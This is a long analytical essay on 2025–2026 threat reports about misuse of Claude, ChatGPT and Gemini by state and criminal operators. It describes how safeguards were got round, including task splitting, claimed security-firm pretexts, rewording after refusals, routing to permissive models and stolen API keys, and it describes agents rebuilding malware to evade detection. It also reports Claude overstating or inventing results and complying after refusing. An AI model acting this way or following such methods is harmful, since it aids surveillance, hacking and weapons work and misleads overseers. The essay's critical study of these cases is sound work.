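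The operators built a framework around Claude Code that split each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators claimed to work for a security firm testing its clients' defences. Claude used ordinary open-source security tools to look for weaknesses, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords on other systems and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. It also kept detailed notes, so the work could continue over several days without a person explaining everything again.

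Anthropic gives two examples of how the hackers divided the work with Claude. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit for it and exploring the victim's network, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to take.

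Overall, Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It says it looked at the speed of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but doesn't explain how it turned these into a percentage. The figure became the best-known claim about the case, but it depends on what is counted. Measured by time, people did between about 1% and 14% of the work in the two examples. Their share of the commands would be even smaller, since a model can issue hundreds while a person reads one summary. But people made nearly all the decisions to attack a particular organisation or take its data.

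Anthropic's shorter public summary says more broadly that AI performed 80 to 90% of "the campaign". The full report's narrower wording is more defensible, because the campaign also included choosing the targets and building the framework, which people did.

The summary also originally said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. Anthropic corrected this the next day to thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second. That is still too fast for someone typing, but an ordinary script can easily reach it. The speed is good evidence of automation but weak evidence that Claude was making the decisions. Records of what Claude did with each result would be better evidence, but Anthropic has not published them.

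According to the full report, Claude also frequently overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results carefully, which must have used up some of the time they had saved. Anthropic calls these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It doesn't say how many of the failed intrusions were due to Claude's errors, how many to the victims' defences, and how many to its own bans.

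Anthropic has high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but its public report gives no evidence for this. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking groups and techniques, describes the group as having only a "likely China nexus". A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said the country does not support hacking, according to DeepLearning.AI's *security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

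### What security researchers doubted

Several security researchers thought the report was exaggerated or impossible to check. Their most practical complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses or file fingerprints that help other organisations recognise the same attacker. According to The Stack's *backlash over anthropic ai cyberattack paper mounts*, an offensive security specialist known as djnn argued that the main purpose of such a report is to inform others about an attack and its traces. Anthropic also didn't name any of the open-source tools involved, according to The Stack. CyberScoop reported that Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, also criticised the lack of transparency.

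This criticism seems right to me as far as the intrusions are concerned.

Indicators of compromise would have let other companies search their own networks and confirm that the attacks took place, but the evidence of how much of the work Claude did is in Anthropic's conversation records.

The news site BleepingComputer asked for technical information and got no answer, according to Digitpatrox. The changes Anthropic lists on its summary page add a link and correct the request rate, but include no indicators. Its September 2026 report includes indicators for several other operations, which at least partly addresses the objection for later cases.

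Other critics doubted that Claude was so autonomous. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things nobody else could. He asked, in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, why the models gave these attackers what they wanted 90% of the time. But Anthropic's figure describes Claude's share of the work, not how often it agreed to a request. Claude could have refused many requests and still done most of the work. Anthropic doesn't say how often Claude refused, so Tentler's underlying question remains open.

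Some researchers said more generally that AI agents could not yet carry out multi-step tasks without human input, and were little better at automating attacks than decades-old hacking tools. There was already some evidence against this. Earlier in 2025, researchers at New York University had used a publicly available version of ChatGPT to build a similar framework that automated large parts of a ransomware attack, according to CyberScoop. The objection looks even weaker after the cases of 2026, although these can show only that Anthropic's account is plausible, not that its percentage was correct.

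Beaumont also argued that the attackers had invented nothing new, and that existing defences would probably detect their open-source tools. Anthropic agrees that the tools were ordinary, but thinks the case matters because a few people could use them against many targets at once. Defenders might not need new ways to detect attacks, as the critics say, but they would still be worse off with an hour to respond than with a week.

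### GTG-20006: malware that AI agents rebuild

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian espionage operation, GTG-20006. Its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the operators to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian state hacking group. Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies and defence companies. The operators also scanned email and remote access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations, so the count of targets presumably excludes some organisations that they only scanned.

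The operators were particularly interested in drones. They copied the mailboxes of at least two manufacturers of drone components and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. They then spent several days taking the system apart to learn about its design, its suppliers and an unannounced product. Elsewhere, they took email records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. They also stole more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies from a government technology authority in North Africa.

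They also reached some targets through hotels. They broke into at least three companies that run guest WiFi, redirected guests' traffic to their own servers, and tried to get the guests to install malware. Microsoft had reported on this technique in July 2026, two months before Anthropic described the case. Microsoft's report supports the account of the break-ins but doesn't confirm what Claude did.

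The hackers used AI at every stage of the operation. It drew up target lists, registered web domains, set up phishing infrastructure, ran commands on victims' systems and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Most unusually, AI agents maintained the malware. They monitored whether security products had begun to detect it. If so, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected, then prepared the new version for use.

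Normally, when a security company learns to recognise a piece of malware, the attacker has to spend time and money on a replacement. Anthropic argues that AI has shifted this burden back to defenders, "at least in theory". It doesn't report how long it took to rebuild the malware, how often this succeeded or how long the new versions stayed undetected. Security products can also look for suspicious behaviour instead of familiar code, which might make it considerably harder for the agents to evade detection.

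### GTG-10007: students with agent swarms

GTG-10007's link to a state is less clear. Anthropic calls it a sustained espionage operation by Chinese speakers who were probably in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two were undergraduates studying computing. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another.

The group targeted roughly 50 organisations, including government agencies in several regions. It took hundreds of megabytes of student data from an education technology company, got into a retailer's live systems, and retrieved names, phone numbers and addresses from a South East Asian government agency.

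It also had Claude search security products and network equipment for zero-days, which are flaws that the manufacturer doesn't yet know about. One agent would take a product's software apart and identify a possible weakness. The system then wrote code to exploit it, tested the code on a copy of the product in the group's lab, and revised it until it worked. In a single month, one such workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days. Some may not have been real, since Claude tended to overstate its findings in the 2025 campaign, but the group did confirm several in one major security product in its lab.

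Another part of the operation barely involved hacking. Thirteen agents ran on a schedule and collected public material, such as US military contract notices, official publications and social media profiles. Other software summarised and scored this material in the style of an intelligence report. Much of this is legal research that a newspaper or university might do, so it would look harmless on its own.

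The foreign government targets and the subjects of the collected material fit Chinese state interests, but Anthropic doesn't name an agency that ordered the work. It also says that the group's hands-on hacking targeted only victims in China, which is odd for a foreign espionage service. The published evidence doesn't establish who the operators were. They could have been contractors, students building a reputation, or people hoping to sell what they found.

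### What people still decided

In all three operations, people delegated long stretches of work but kept some control over the most consequential choices.

| | GTG-1002 | GTG-20006 | GTG-10007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to a state | China, high confidence | Consistent with Russian state espionage | Fits Chinese state interests, no sponsor named |
| Organisations targeted | Roughly 30 | More than 20 | Roughly 50 |
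| Work done without supervision | Scanning, finding flaws, testing passwords, sorting data | Rebuilding malware, renewing stolen access, copying files from victims' cloud storage | Searching for flaws, reconnaissance, collecting public material |
| Work done by people | Choosing targets, approving exploits, use of stolen passwords and final theft | Choosing each target, adjusting the workflows | Developing the workflows, using their results, hands-on work during intrusions |

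Anthropic estimates that people made critical decisions at perhaps four to six points in each GTG-1002 hacking campaign, such as approving the move from reconnaissance to an actual attack. They may not have understood everything they approved. Someone who spends two minutes on a summary of four hours' work depends heavily on the summary, and Claude's summaries were sometimes wrong.

The division of labour probably reflects the operators' priorities as well as the models' abilities. An intelligence service wants particular information from particular organisations, and attacking the wrong ministry could cause a diplomatic crisis. It would therefore have reason to keep a person in charge of choosing targets even if a model could do it well.

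Giving a model more autonomy doesn't necessarily lead to more harm. Anthropic says several of the most serious compromises in its September report came from operations in which a person directed every step. Autonomy lets the same number of people attack more organisations, but a spy may value one well-chosen victim more than many others.

### Why did Microsoft and Anthropic describe agentic use so differently?

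In March 2026, Microsoft wrote that it had seen hackers experiment with agentic AI but not use it at scale. In September, Anthropic reported that AI had carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations it described. The six months between the reports probably don't fully explain the difference. GTG-1002 had attacked its targets half a year before Microsoft's report. Anthropic's new cases began in December 2025, and it doesn't date most of them precisely, so some may have been under way when Microsoft was writing.

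Google's assessment is a better comparison because it came out in the same month as Anthropic's, so timing can't explain how they differ. On September 8, Google said it had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic described operations that ran for hours or days with minimal human input.

Google's and Anthropic's findings differ partly because the companies define autonomy differently. Google's report included a suspected criminal who used a chatbot and a set of agent instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours. Google evidently didn't count this as fully autonomous, but Anthropic might well have put it near the autonomous end of its range. Criminals and a hacktivist, not state-linked groups, also carried out the most autonomous break-ins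 that Anthropic reported.

Vantage point matters too, since Anthropic could read the sessions in which Claude ran the commands, and neither Microsoft nor Google could.

The selection of cases matters even more for the word "most". Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and novel, and an operation in which AI agents attack dozens of organisations is much more likely to meet that standard than a request for help with a script. Microsoft was describing hackers in general. Both companies could therefore be right, because agentic use could be typical of notable cases and still be rare among all the hackers who use AI.

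Hackers' use of the models does seem to have changed over time, though. The best evidence comes from comparing Google's findings over time, since its sources stayed broadly the same. In February 2026, Google saw no paradigm shift, but in November it used that phrase for the move towards attacks at machine speed. It had found a system that compared web applications before and after a security update, worked out which flaw the update had fixed, and wrote and launched an exploit with no human involved. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* notes that in September Google had described only early, partly automated efforts of this kind. The FBI also warned on November 13 that hackers had been using one of the public agent frameworks against organisations in several sectors since at least August.

 

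None of this shows that state hackers have moved as quickly as criminals. Google did not link the automated system to a state. The comments in its configuration file were in Russian, and one described the system as a pilot. Its operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google found the system on a server that the operator had left exposed, so a more careful group with a similar system might have gone unnoticed.

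According to Help Net Security, Google reported that suspected Chinese espionage groups were experimenting with the public frameworks and that one was building its own. For now, these frameworks speed up attacks but leave traces that make them easier to catch. A criminal who wants to steal passwords from thousands of companies in an afternoon may accept that risk, but a spy who hopes to read a ministry's email for a year has more reason to wait, or to use AI to keep malware hidden, as GTG-20006 did.

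## What did refusals and filters do in the documented cases?

Between January and July 2026, Anthropic disrupted an Iranian operator, GTG-30006, who was using Claude to build tools for spying on people inside Iran. The operator worked from free accounts registered as 16 organisations with one user each. Some of the work was on websites that posed as services for bypassing internet censorship, or as an invented Persian-language news brand, and served malware only to visitors in Iran. Other pages imitated login windows from Microsoft and an antivirus company, and sent whatever the visitor typed to the operator.

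Claude also helped with a spying program for Windows that took screenshots, collected passwords saved in the browser and recorded keystrokes while the Telegram app was in use. An Android app copied a phone's contacts, messages and media. Other scripts were meant to download entire Microsoft 365 mailboxes, including deleted messages. Anthropic says the operator used Claude to develop and test these tools, not to run live attacks, and does not give a number of victims.

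Claude refused nine out of ten requests that were malicious on their face, though Anthropic doesn't say whether there were exactly ten such requests or many more. The safeguards performed less consistently when the operator broke the projects into pieces and spread them over later, smaller sessions, but Anthropic gives no refusal rate for those sessions. The operator still ended up with a range of tools, so the refusals seem to have delayed the work at most.

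### Five outcomes

The table sorts the better-documented cases by what happened to the operator's requests. GTG-30006 appears twice because the safeguards handled its openly malicious requests differently from the work it split up. The biological cases keep Anthropic's numbering.

| Outcome | Case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | GTG-30006, Iranian spying tools | Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests |
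| Blocked | Campaign against Sanae Takaichi | ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan |
| Blocked | Biological case 1, virus research | A classifier blocked every exchange about a grant application |
| Refused, then obtained by rewording | GTG-14021, Chinese police and state security | Claude refused a report, then wrote guidance that named ten citizens |
| Refused, then obtained by rewording | Election platform for Malaysia | The operator negotiated milder wording and kept building |
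| Refused in part | GTG-14010, recruitment of informants in Syria | Claude refused the most severe requests but helped with the recruitment |
| Refused in part | GTG-34007, Iranian surveillance units | Claude refused explicit profiling but wrote surveillance software |
| Refused in part | GTG-87001, guided weapons in Yemen | The safeguards blocked many requests, but not all |
| Answered because each request looked harmless | GTG-30006, divided work | Small web-development tasks added up to phishing pages |
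| Answered because each request looked harmless | GTG-27006, Russian procurement | Claude helped with price requests, tenders and supplier searches |
| Answered because each request looked harmless | GTG-15001, fake dating apps | The conversations read like ordinary role-play |
| Answered because the safeguard was not designed to cover it | Biological case 2, bird flu | Weaker models answered what filters block on stronger ones |
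| Answered because the safeguard was not designed to cover it | Biological cases 3, 4 and 5 | Research with both medical and harmful uses went through |

The company that holds the records can fairly easily establish that a model refused something. It is harder to know why a model answered, so the lower half of the table depends much more on Anthropic's own explanations, some of which fit the published facts better than others.

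### How a purpose disappears between conversations

A phishing site needs a login form, code that forwards whatever the visitor enters, and perhaps a rule that shows different pages in different countries. Honest web developers ask for all of these too, and they make a phishing site only when combined under a false brand name. Shops have login forms, small firms forward their contact forms to a messaging app, and video services have to follow licences that differ by country.

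If one honest developer in a hundred asked for each of these three features in a given month, and the requests were unrelated, only one in a million would ask for all three. The requests are actually related, since a legitimate project might well need all three features, but the combination is still much stronger evidence of misuse than any single request. Neither a model that starts each conversation afresh nor a classifier that scores one exchange at a time can detect the combination.

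Someone who reviews the whole account has a better chance of spotting misuse, but GTG-30006 made even this difficult by using 16 organisations, which an investigator would first have to link. Reviews also usually happen after the model has written the code.

Splitting the work into small requests explains the phishing pages better than it explains the Windows program. Anthropic describes the phishing work as a series of individually benign web-development requests, but it doesn't explain how the operator got help with the part of the Windows program that recorded what someone typed in a private messaging app. Such a component has few legitimate uses outside security testing, however small the request.

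In the GTG-27006 case, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find intermediaries, request quotes and draft tender documents for goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic says such activity is particularly hard to prevent because the requests seem "individually mundane", and most of them probably were. But the user also had Claude write briefings for his director that openly described the purchases as a way to evade European trade controls. Those briefings gave Claude enough context to recognize the purpose of the purchases, but Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude objected to writing them.

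### Surveillance by operators who stated their purpose

In some of the surveillance cases, the operators told Claude whom they worked for, so missing context explains even less. GTG-14021 consisted of three operations, linked to Chinese police and state security bodies, that supported "stability maintenance", the Chinese authorities' term for suppressing unrest and dissent.

In the operation linked to a police academy student, Claude first refused to produce a weekly stability report, but the user prompted it again and received guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". The guidance grouped them by what the police should do, such as stop them from filing petitions, summon them for coercive questioning or monitor them closely. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts this took or what the user changed.

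A local state security bureau had Claude write daily briefings about dissidents and civil society groups abroad. Its staff turned the workflow into a manual that included an instruction for Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state. The bureau also asked Claude for the meeting point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver and the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. Anthropic considers this scouting of protests the most serious part of the case. In the remaining operation, a municipal cyber police unit used Claude Code to query a government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors.

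Anthropic admits that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" across these operations. In one, Claude correctly refused a request but complied after further prompting, and in another it complied over many sessions without any safeguard intervening. The company says it is using the findings in new safeguards and in training.

This seems to me a more serious failure than the phishing pages, because GTG-30006 hid the purpose of the work, whereas the bureau stated it in the instructions. Claude may have complied because governments everywhere employ people to summarise the news, and a request to act as a government analyst resembles that job. But summarising the news does not involve asking where protesters will gather or which citizens the police should summon.

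Anthropic mentions no refusals in two other Chinese operations. In GTG-14022, a probable contractor had Claude turn from 15 to more than 30 foreign news articles a day into briefings for officials and score each item by political sensitivity. Some of the briefings recommended enforcement measures that only a state could take. In GTG-14020, an operator had Claude compile files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhist groups and members of Falun Gong, including anything that might be used as leverage over them.

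None of this fits the table very well. Not all the requests looked harmless, and Anthropic doesn't claim they fell outside what its safeguards should cover, since its usage policy prohibits this sort of surveillance. The simplest explanation is that the safeguards failed.

### Does a partial refusal protect anyone?

Claude refused only the worst requests in GTG-14010, an operation that tried to recruit informants close to Uyghur armed units in Syria. The operator collected conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude still turned them into structured records and profiles of people who might be open to recruitment because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. The operator singled out people whose relatives the Chinese authorities could threaten because they still lived in Xinjiang.

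Claude then helped plan the approach, wrote messages in Syrian Arabic and translated the replies as they came in. It also played an Arabic-speaking expert who checked whether the deception was convincing. It declined several requests for help with covert interrogation and with creating fake personas on a large scale.

These refusals probably had some value, because thousands of convincing personas would have let the operator approach many more people, and help with an interrogation could have led directly to someone being hurt. But Claude did supply the translation and the messages, which made the recruitment possible because the operator didn't speak Arabic. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone agreed to become an informant.

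In GTG-34007, Claude refused requests for content but fulfilled requests for software. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two connected units that it links with high confidence to Iranian paramilitary and domestic security bodies. One unit claimed to have monitored and profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. The other, based in Qom, used Claude to do its engineering work. Its main product was a browser extension that was disguised as a prayer-times tool and collected the identities of social media users in bulk. Both units fed data into a shared system, where each person's file listed their beliefs, criminal record and online accounts, and had a separate tab for "action".

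Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but the safeguards let through many requests for surveillance software. This is a strange distinction if the aim is to limit harm, because a written profile covers one person, while a working program can produce thousands of profiles without further requests to the model. Some code can look neutral, since a delivery company could also use a program that matches phone numbers to names. But Claude also wrote a national-ID phishing page for the unit and helped build a bot that filed mass complaints on Telegram, and these are harder to mistake for business software. Even the refusals of profiling were incomplete, because the first unit used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and ended up with a list of 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

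The largest piece of surveillance software in the report came from Mali. In GTG-50027, one subscriber, probably a consultant in the capital, Bamako, had Claude do most of the engineering for a state intelligence platform designed to monitor roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. At the subscriber's request, Claude removed the check for a court order from the component that compiles a file on any given phone number. That request was a fairly clear warning sign, but Anthropic doesn't mention Claude refusing any part of the work.

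### Guided weapons in Yemen

The group in northern Yemen, GTG-87001, had three weapons programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic design. It used Claude Code in place of human engineers to develop software that steers and stabilises a weapon in flight. The group ran several copies of Claude at once, assigning one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the code.

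The safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the group's requests. The group concealed what the software was for and divided the work between sessions. This kind of software is easier to disguise than an explosive because civilian drones also have to hold a course and estimate their position. The group started from an open-source autopilot.

The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group returned to Claude to try to find out why. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude answered. Whether it did matters a lot for judging the safeguards, because an explanation of a failed test may help a weapons engineer more than dozens of routine programming answers. Anthropic didn't publish a count of blocked requests, and such a count wouldn't show how much each answer helped.

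Anthropic has no evidence that the group put a working weapon into service, but it doesn't claim that its safeguards prevented it. It has since launched new classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. These may catch more of this work, but a flight-control question from someone who never mentions a rocket will still be hard for them to flag.

Users in other weapons cases needed less disguise. In GTG-17002, a Chinese researcher had Claude build software for jamming radars and suppressing air defences, and then changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The software ranked targets by value and vulnerability. Anthropic used material flagged by its safeguards to help identify the researcher, but the flags evidently didn't stop the work, as Claude and the researcher produced 12 versions of the program.

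### Biology: what the filters were built to miss

The biological cases differ from the others because the users were working scientists and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. It withholds their countries and institutions. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, called such cases "an incredibly nuanced situation" in a New York Times interview quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Even in case 1, where a classifier blocked every exchange about the grant application, he said the company didn't know whether anyone intended to turn the research into a weapon.

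In case 2, a researcher in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude spent several weeks planning research on how a dangerous form of bird flu adapts to mammals. Such research can help health authorities recognise a natural pandemic strain early, but it can also produce a dangerous virus or the knowledge to make one. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about study design, data analysis and the scientific literature.

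All of this happened on models from Anthropic's weakest class. Anthropic says this was because its classifiers robustly block such content on its stronger models. It judges that the researcher got mainly clerical help, and much less help than a more capable model would have given.

The filters therefore reduced the quality of the help without ending it. This is a real benefit if the stronger models are much better at biology, as Anthropic says they are. But the evidence that the filters forced the researcher onto weaker models is less conclusive than Anthropic's wording suggests, because Anthropic doesn't mention any failed attempts on a stronger one. The researcher might have chosen a weak model for its price. However, the researcher moved to another weak model when Anthropic retired the one in use, which supports Anthropic's account.

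In case 3, a reseller's customer used the far more capable Opus 5 to draft a grant application about orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. Claude wrote the whole application in about an hour, including its central hypothesis and experimental design. The application proposed to weaken a virus, and the classifiers let it through. Anthropic points out that a researcher who knows how to weaken a virus also knows what to preserve or strengthen. This project got an entire research proposal, whereas the planned bird flu project got only clerical help. The difference was largely in the stated aim, which a filter can't verify.

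Cases 4 and 5 concerned venoms and toxins. One researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of venom components and a system for designing new ones, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other medicines. The other redesigned several toxins by computer as part of a national research programme. That researcher also had Claude help write quarterly progress reports, and told it to be vague about what some of the substances were.

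The biological classifier hardly interfered with either project, and Anthropic says "this was by design". Its purpose is to stop novices from getting information about known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Neither researcher was a novice, and both were working on new compounds. It would therefore be somewhat unfair to call this a failure of the classifier, although one can still ask why there was no other safeguard against this kind of work.

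Anthropic eventually banned both accounts because their users were in unsupported countries. A scientist doing the same work on toxins in a supported country would not have broken the rule that led to the bans.

### Can trusted access do better than a filter?

Anthropic uses these cases to make a general point about dual use, meaning that the same knowledge can serve both good and harmful purposes. It argues that researchers need much the same information to develop a vaccine as to make a virus more dangerous. A capable person with bad intentions will describe the work as medical research, and some scientists may not know what their own work is for. Anthropic concludes that the purpose of a request can't be reliably judged from its text, so a filter can't block the harmful use without also blocking the beneficial one.

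Anthropic concludes that "trusted user programs" are the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities. In such a programme, the developer checks users' identities and gives those it approves access to capabilities that it blocks for everyone else. Anthropic would still filter the most dangerous content, but would also use information about accounts and institutions and retain some data.

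The first half of this argument is convincing. Cases 3 to 5 are good examples of requests that a better filter couldn't classify, because the text didn't include the fact needed to judge them. The conclusion is weaker, since verifying people doesn't reveal their purpose either.

Anthropic cites the historical example of Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Many would have passed an identity check, and they could have described their intentions honestly. The bird flu researcher likewise worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context. A trusted-user programme would therefore have to assess institutions and governments as well as individuals, much as export licensing does.

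Approved accounts would also be worth stealing. Anthropic reports that some groups already try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking extortion group, attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, hoping to get access to an unreleased Claude model. The group failed, but a programme with thousands of approved laboratories would give attackers many more ways in.

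Still, such a programme could be an improvement. A check at sign-up would make anonymous resale harder, and users who have given their real names have something to lose. It could also help honest scientists. Anthropic launched its recent models, most notably Fable 5, with safeguards that restrict a wide range of dual-use biological questions for everybody. A vaccine researcher who keeps running into those filters may find access worth filling in a form and waiting a few days.

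Requiring proof of employment and a biosafety committee's approval would burden an independent researcher or a three-person start-up much more than a large university. Scientists in unsupported countries would presumably get no access, whatever they work on. A rule based on institutions would also have shut out the ordinary civilian science that made up most of what Anthropic found in its 30-day sweep of activity linked to adversarial states. Anthropic publishes no figures on how many legitimate questions its biological filters block, so outsiders cannot compare the burden on legitimate users with the harm prevented.

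Anthropic also stands to gain from a trusted-user programme, which would let it decide which laboratories may use its best models and on what terms. Retaining data would let it see their unpublished research. The company writes that researchers inadvertently disclose secrets with defensive value, and suggests that this early insight could support policy or, in extreme cases, law enforcement. Scientists might reasonably hesitate to join on those terms. According to Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* (2026), the company was also planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, and investors would be reassured to hear that it knows who its users are.

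Anthropic's interest in the argument doesn't make it wrong, and the company would lose customers who fail the check or don't want to take it. But it could reduce the conflict of interest by letting someone else, such as a public research funder, decide who qualifies. The five cases support the claim that filters alone are not enough, though they don't show that the developer has to control access.

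### What OpenAI and Google disclose

OpenAI is much more explicit about its models' refusals than about the cases where they gave operators what they wanted. The executive summary of its February 2026 report mentions the refusal to help plan the campaign against Takaichi, and OpenAI acknowledges that the campaign went ahead anyway.

In an operation that OpenAI calls "Silver Lining Playbook", for example, a few accounts, probably in China, had ChatGPT draft emails from a supposed Hong Kong consultancy inviting American state officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. The emails' style resembled an intelligence service's first approach to a possible source. ChatGPT also told the users where federal offices are and which states have many federal employees, and explained to a self-described novice how to install face-swapping software.

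OpenAI notes that the answers drew on public information and that the requests sometimes resembled normal recruitment or software installation. Both points are fair, and the case would belong with the harmless-looking requests in the table. OpenAI couldn't establish whether the users sent the emails, and it doesn't discuss whether ChatGPT should have answered differently. The route of a protest march in Vancouver was presumably public too, but Anthropic still included that case among those where its safeguards had performed unevenly.

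The scam cases are harder to excuse. OpenAI reproduces the fake bar association card and one of the victim lists that its models produced, but attributes them to the scammers rather than to failures of its safeguards. In the case linked to the Russian network Rybar, a user asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for what appeared to be an election interference team in Africa. This request was at least as clearly about political interference as the plan against Takaichi, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the model refused.

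A developer can also learn a lot from the requests its model answers. In October 2026, OpenAI exposed Russian operators who had used ChatGPT to write their internal reports. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said that using AI as a shortcut had helped to get them caught, according to KJZZ. If ChatGPT had refused, the operators could have written the reports by hand, and OpenAI would have known less. So an answer is not necessarily a failure if someone is watching the account. In the same disclosure, OpenAI reported that Iranian operators had used ChatGPT to pitch and polish articles by seven invented authors, and had got almost 100 of the articles published.

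Google describes one clear failure, the operator who used the capture-the-flag story, but presents it alongside the improvements that followed. For most of the state-linked groups in its 2026 trackers, Google focuses on what they asked Gemini to do. The thousands of prompts from the North Korean group APT45 would be a good test of the safeguards if Google published how many Gemini declined.

Counting admitted failures would therefore make Claude look like the worst of the three models, mainly because Anthropic admits more of them. But Anthropic's reporting is also uneven. It mentions refusals or blocks in four of its ten surveillance cases, two of its nine influence operations and one of its six weapons cases. It mentions no refusals in the case studies of its 37-page chapter on hacking, so Claude may have refused many of the requests from the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates or the Russian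 spies of GTG-20006, or none.

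## Does banning accounts stop the operators?

Many operators got useful answers despite refusals and filters, which left the developer to close their accounts. Anthropic says it "disrupted" four weapons-development cases, meaning that it banned every account it could link to the operators, "which shut down the whole operation". But a ban can't guarantee that the operators stop their work, and the missile engineers in Yemen, for example, already had simulation software that worked without Claude.

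### What a ban takes away

A banned operator immediately loses access to the model, which matters most to someone who can't do the work alone. For example, if the operator who was recruiting informants in Syria had been banned mid-conversation, they could not have replied until they found another translator.

The operator may also lose stored work, such as old conversations and uploaded files. Someone who drafts everything in a chat window could lose months of material, but Claude Code saves programs in the user's own project files, where they remain after a ban. Some operators also keep their instructions outside the account. The operator linked to officials in the United Arab Emirates ran an AI persona on a private platform, with a doctrine file that gave Claude the same mission in hundreds of sessions. The operator could probably use that file with another company's model after making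 a few changes.

A ban delays the operator, who has to find new accounts and perhaps adapt their software. A week's delay hardly matters to a missile programme that takes years, but it could ruin a campaign timed to an election. The operator keeps their skills, any stolen data and any finished software, and can still try other companies' models.

### Back within days

The best-documented case of an operator returning after a ban involves the platform that gave life scientists in unsupported countries access to Claude. In May 2026, Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relay networks that hid its users' locations, and informed governments and other affected AI companies. The operator regained access within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new names.

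The operator then changed the platform to send biology requests to other, more permissive models. Before releasing the change, they tested it with requests that Claude would normally refuse, and the test failed if any of them reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this. The operator had described the job as reducing unnecessary refusals, which many honest developers also want.

Refusals and filters had already moved some of the work to other models before Anthropic banned anyone. The platform's developers knew that Anthropic's classifiers annoyed their customers, so the platform sent requests to a competitor's model if Claude was likely to refuse them. Anthropic doesn't say which models received the requests or how they answered, so the scientists may have got anything from another refusal to substantial help.

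The virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit texts about it. These texts emphasised that the changes to the virus removed biological functions, whereas the original grant application had proposed enhancing the virus. Anthropic takes the texts as evidence that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

Anthropic learned more about the platform from what the operator did after returning. A developer that recognises a returning operator can sometimes gain useful information by watching for a while, but the operator keeps getting help in the meantime.

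### A second pool of accounts

Some operators don't need to open new accounts after a ban because they already have others. According to Anthropic, people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba ran the largest distillation campaign it has measured, collecting Claude's written reasoning to train Alibaba's Qwen models. At the campaign's peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts exchanged nearly 3 million messages and answers with Claude per day. If the traffic was spread evenly, closing one account would have reduced it by about 0.03%.

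Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, but the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so they probably belonged to proxy services with several large customers.

Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, but it doesn't say when it banned the first pool of accounts, so we can't tell how much the ban achieved. The operators would have collected most of their data before a ban in late July, but after a ban in May.

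Anthropic now tries to link suspicious accounts to a particular organisation and act against them together. It can also require users to prove their identity, and bans those who don't. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training another model than the full text. This measure also affects accounts that Anthropic hasn't yet noticed, but Anthropic reports that some companies found ways to recover the full reasoning.

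### Stolen keys

A ban is even less useful against an operator who uses other people's accounts. In the spring of 2026, GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist (a hacker with political motives), ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys. The hacktivist wrote a tool to find keys that companies had accidentally left in publicly available software. The tool switched between these keys, so the hacktivist's requests were mixed in with those of the rightful owners.

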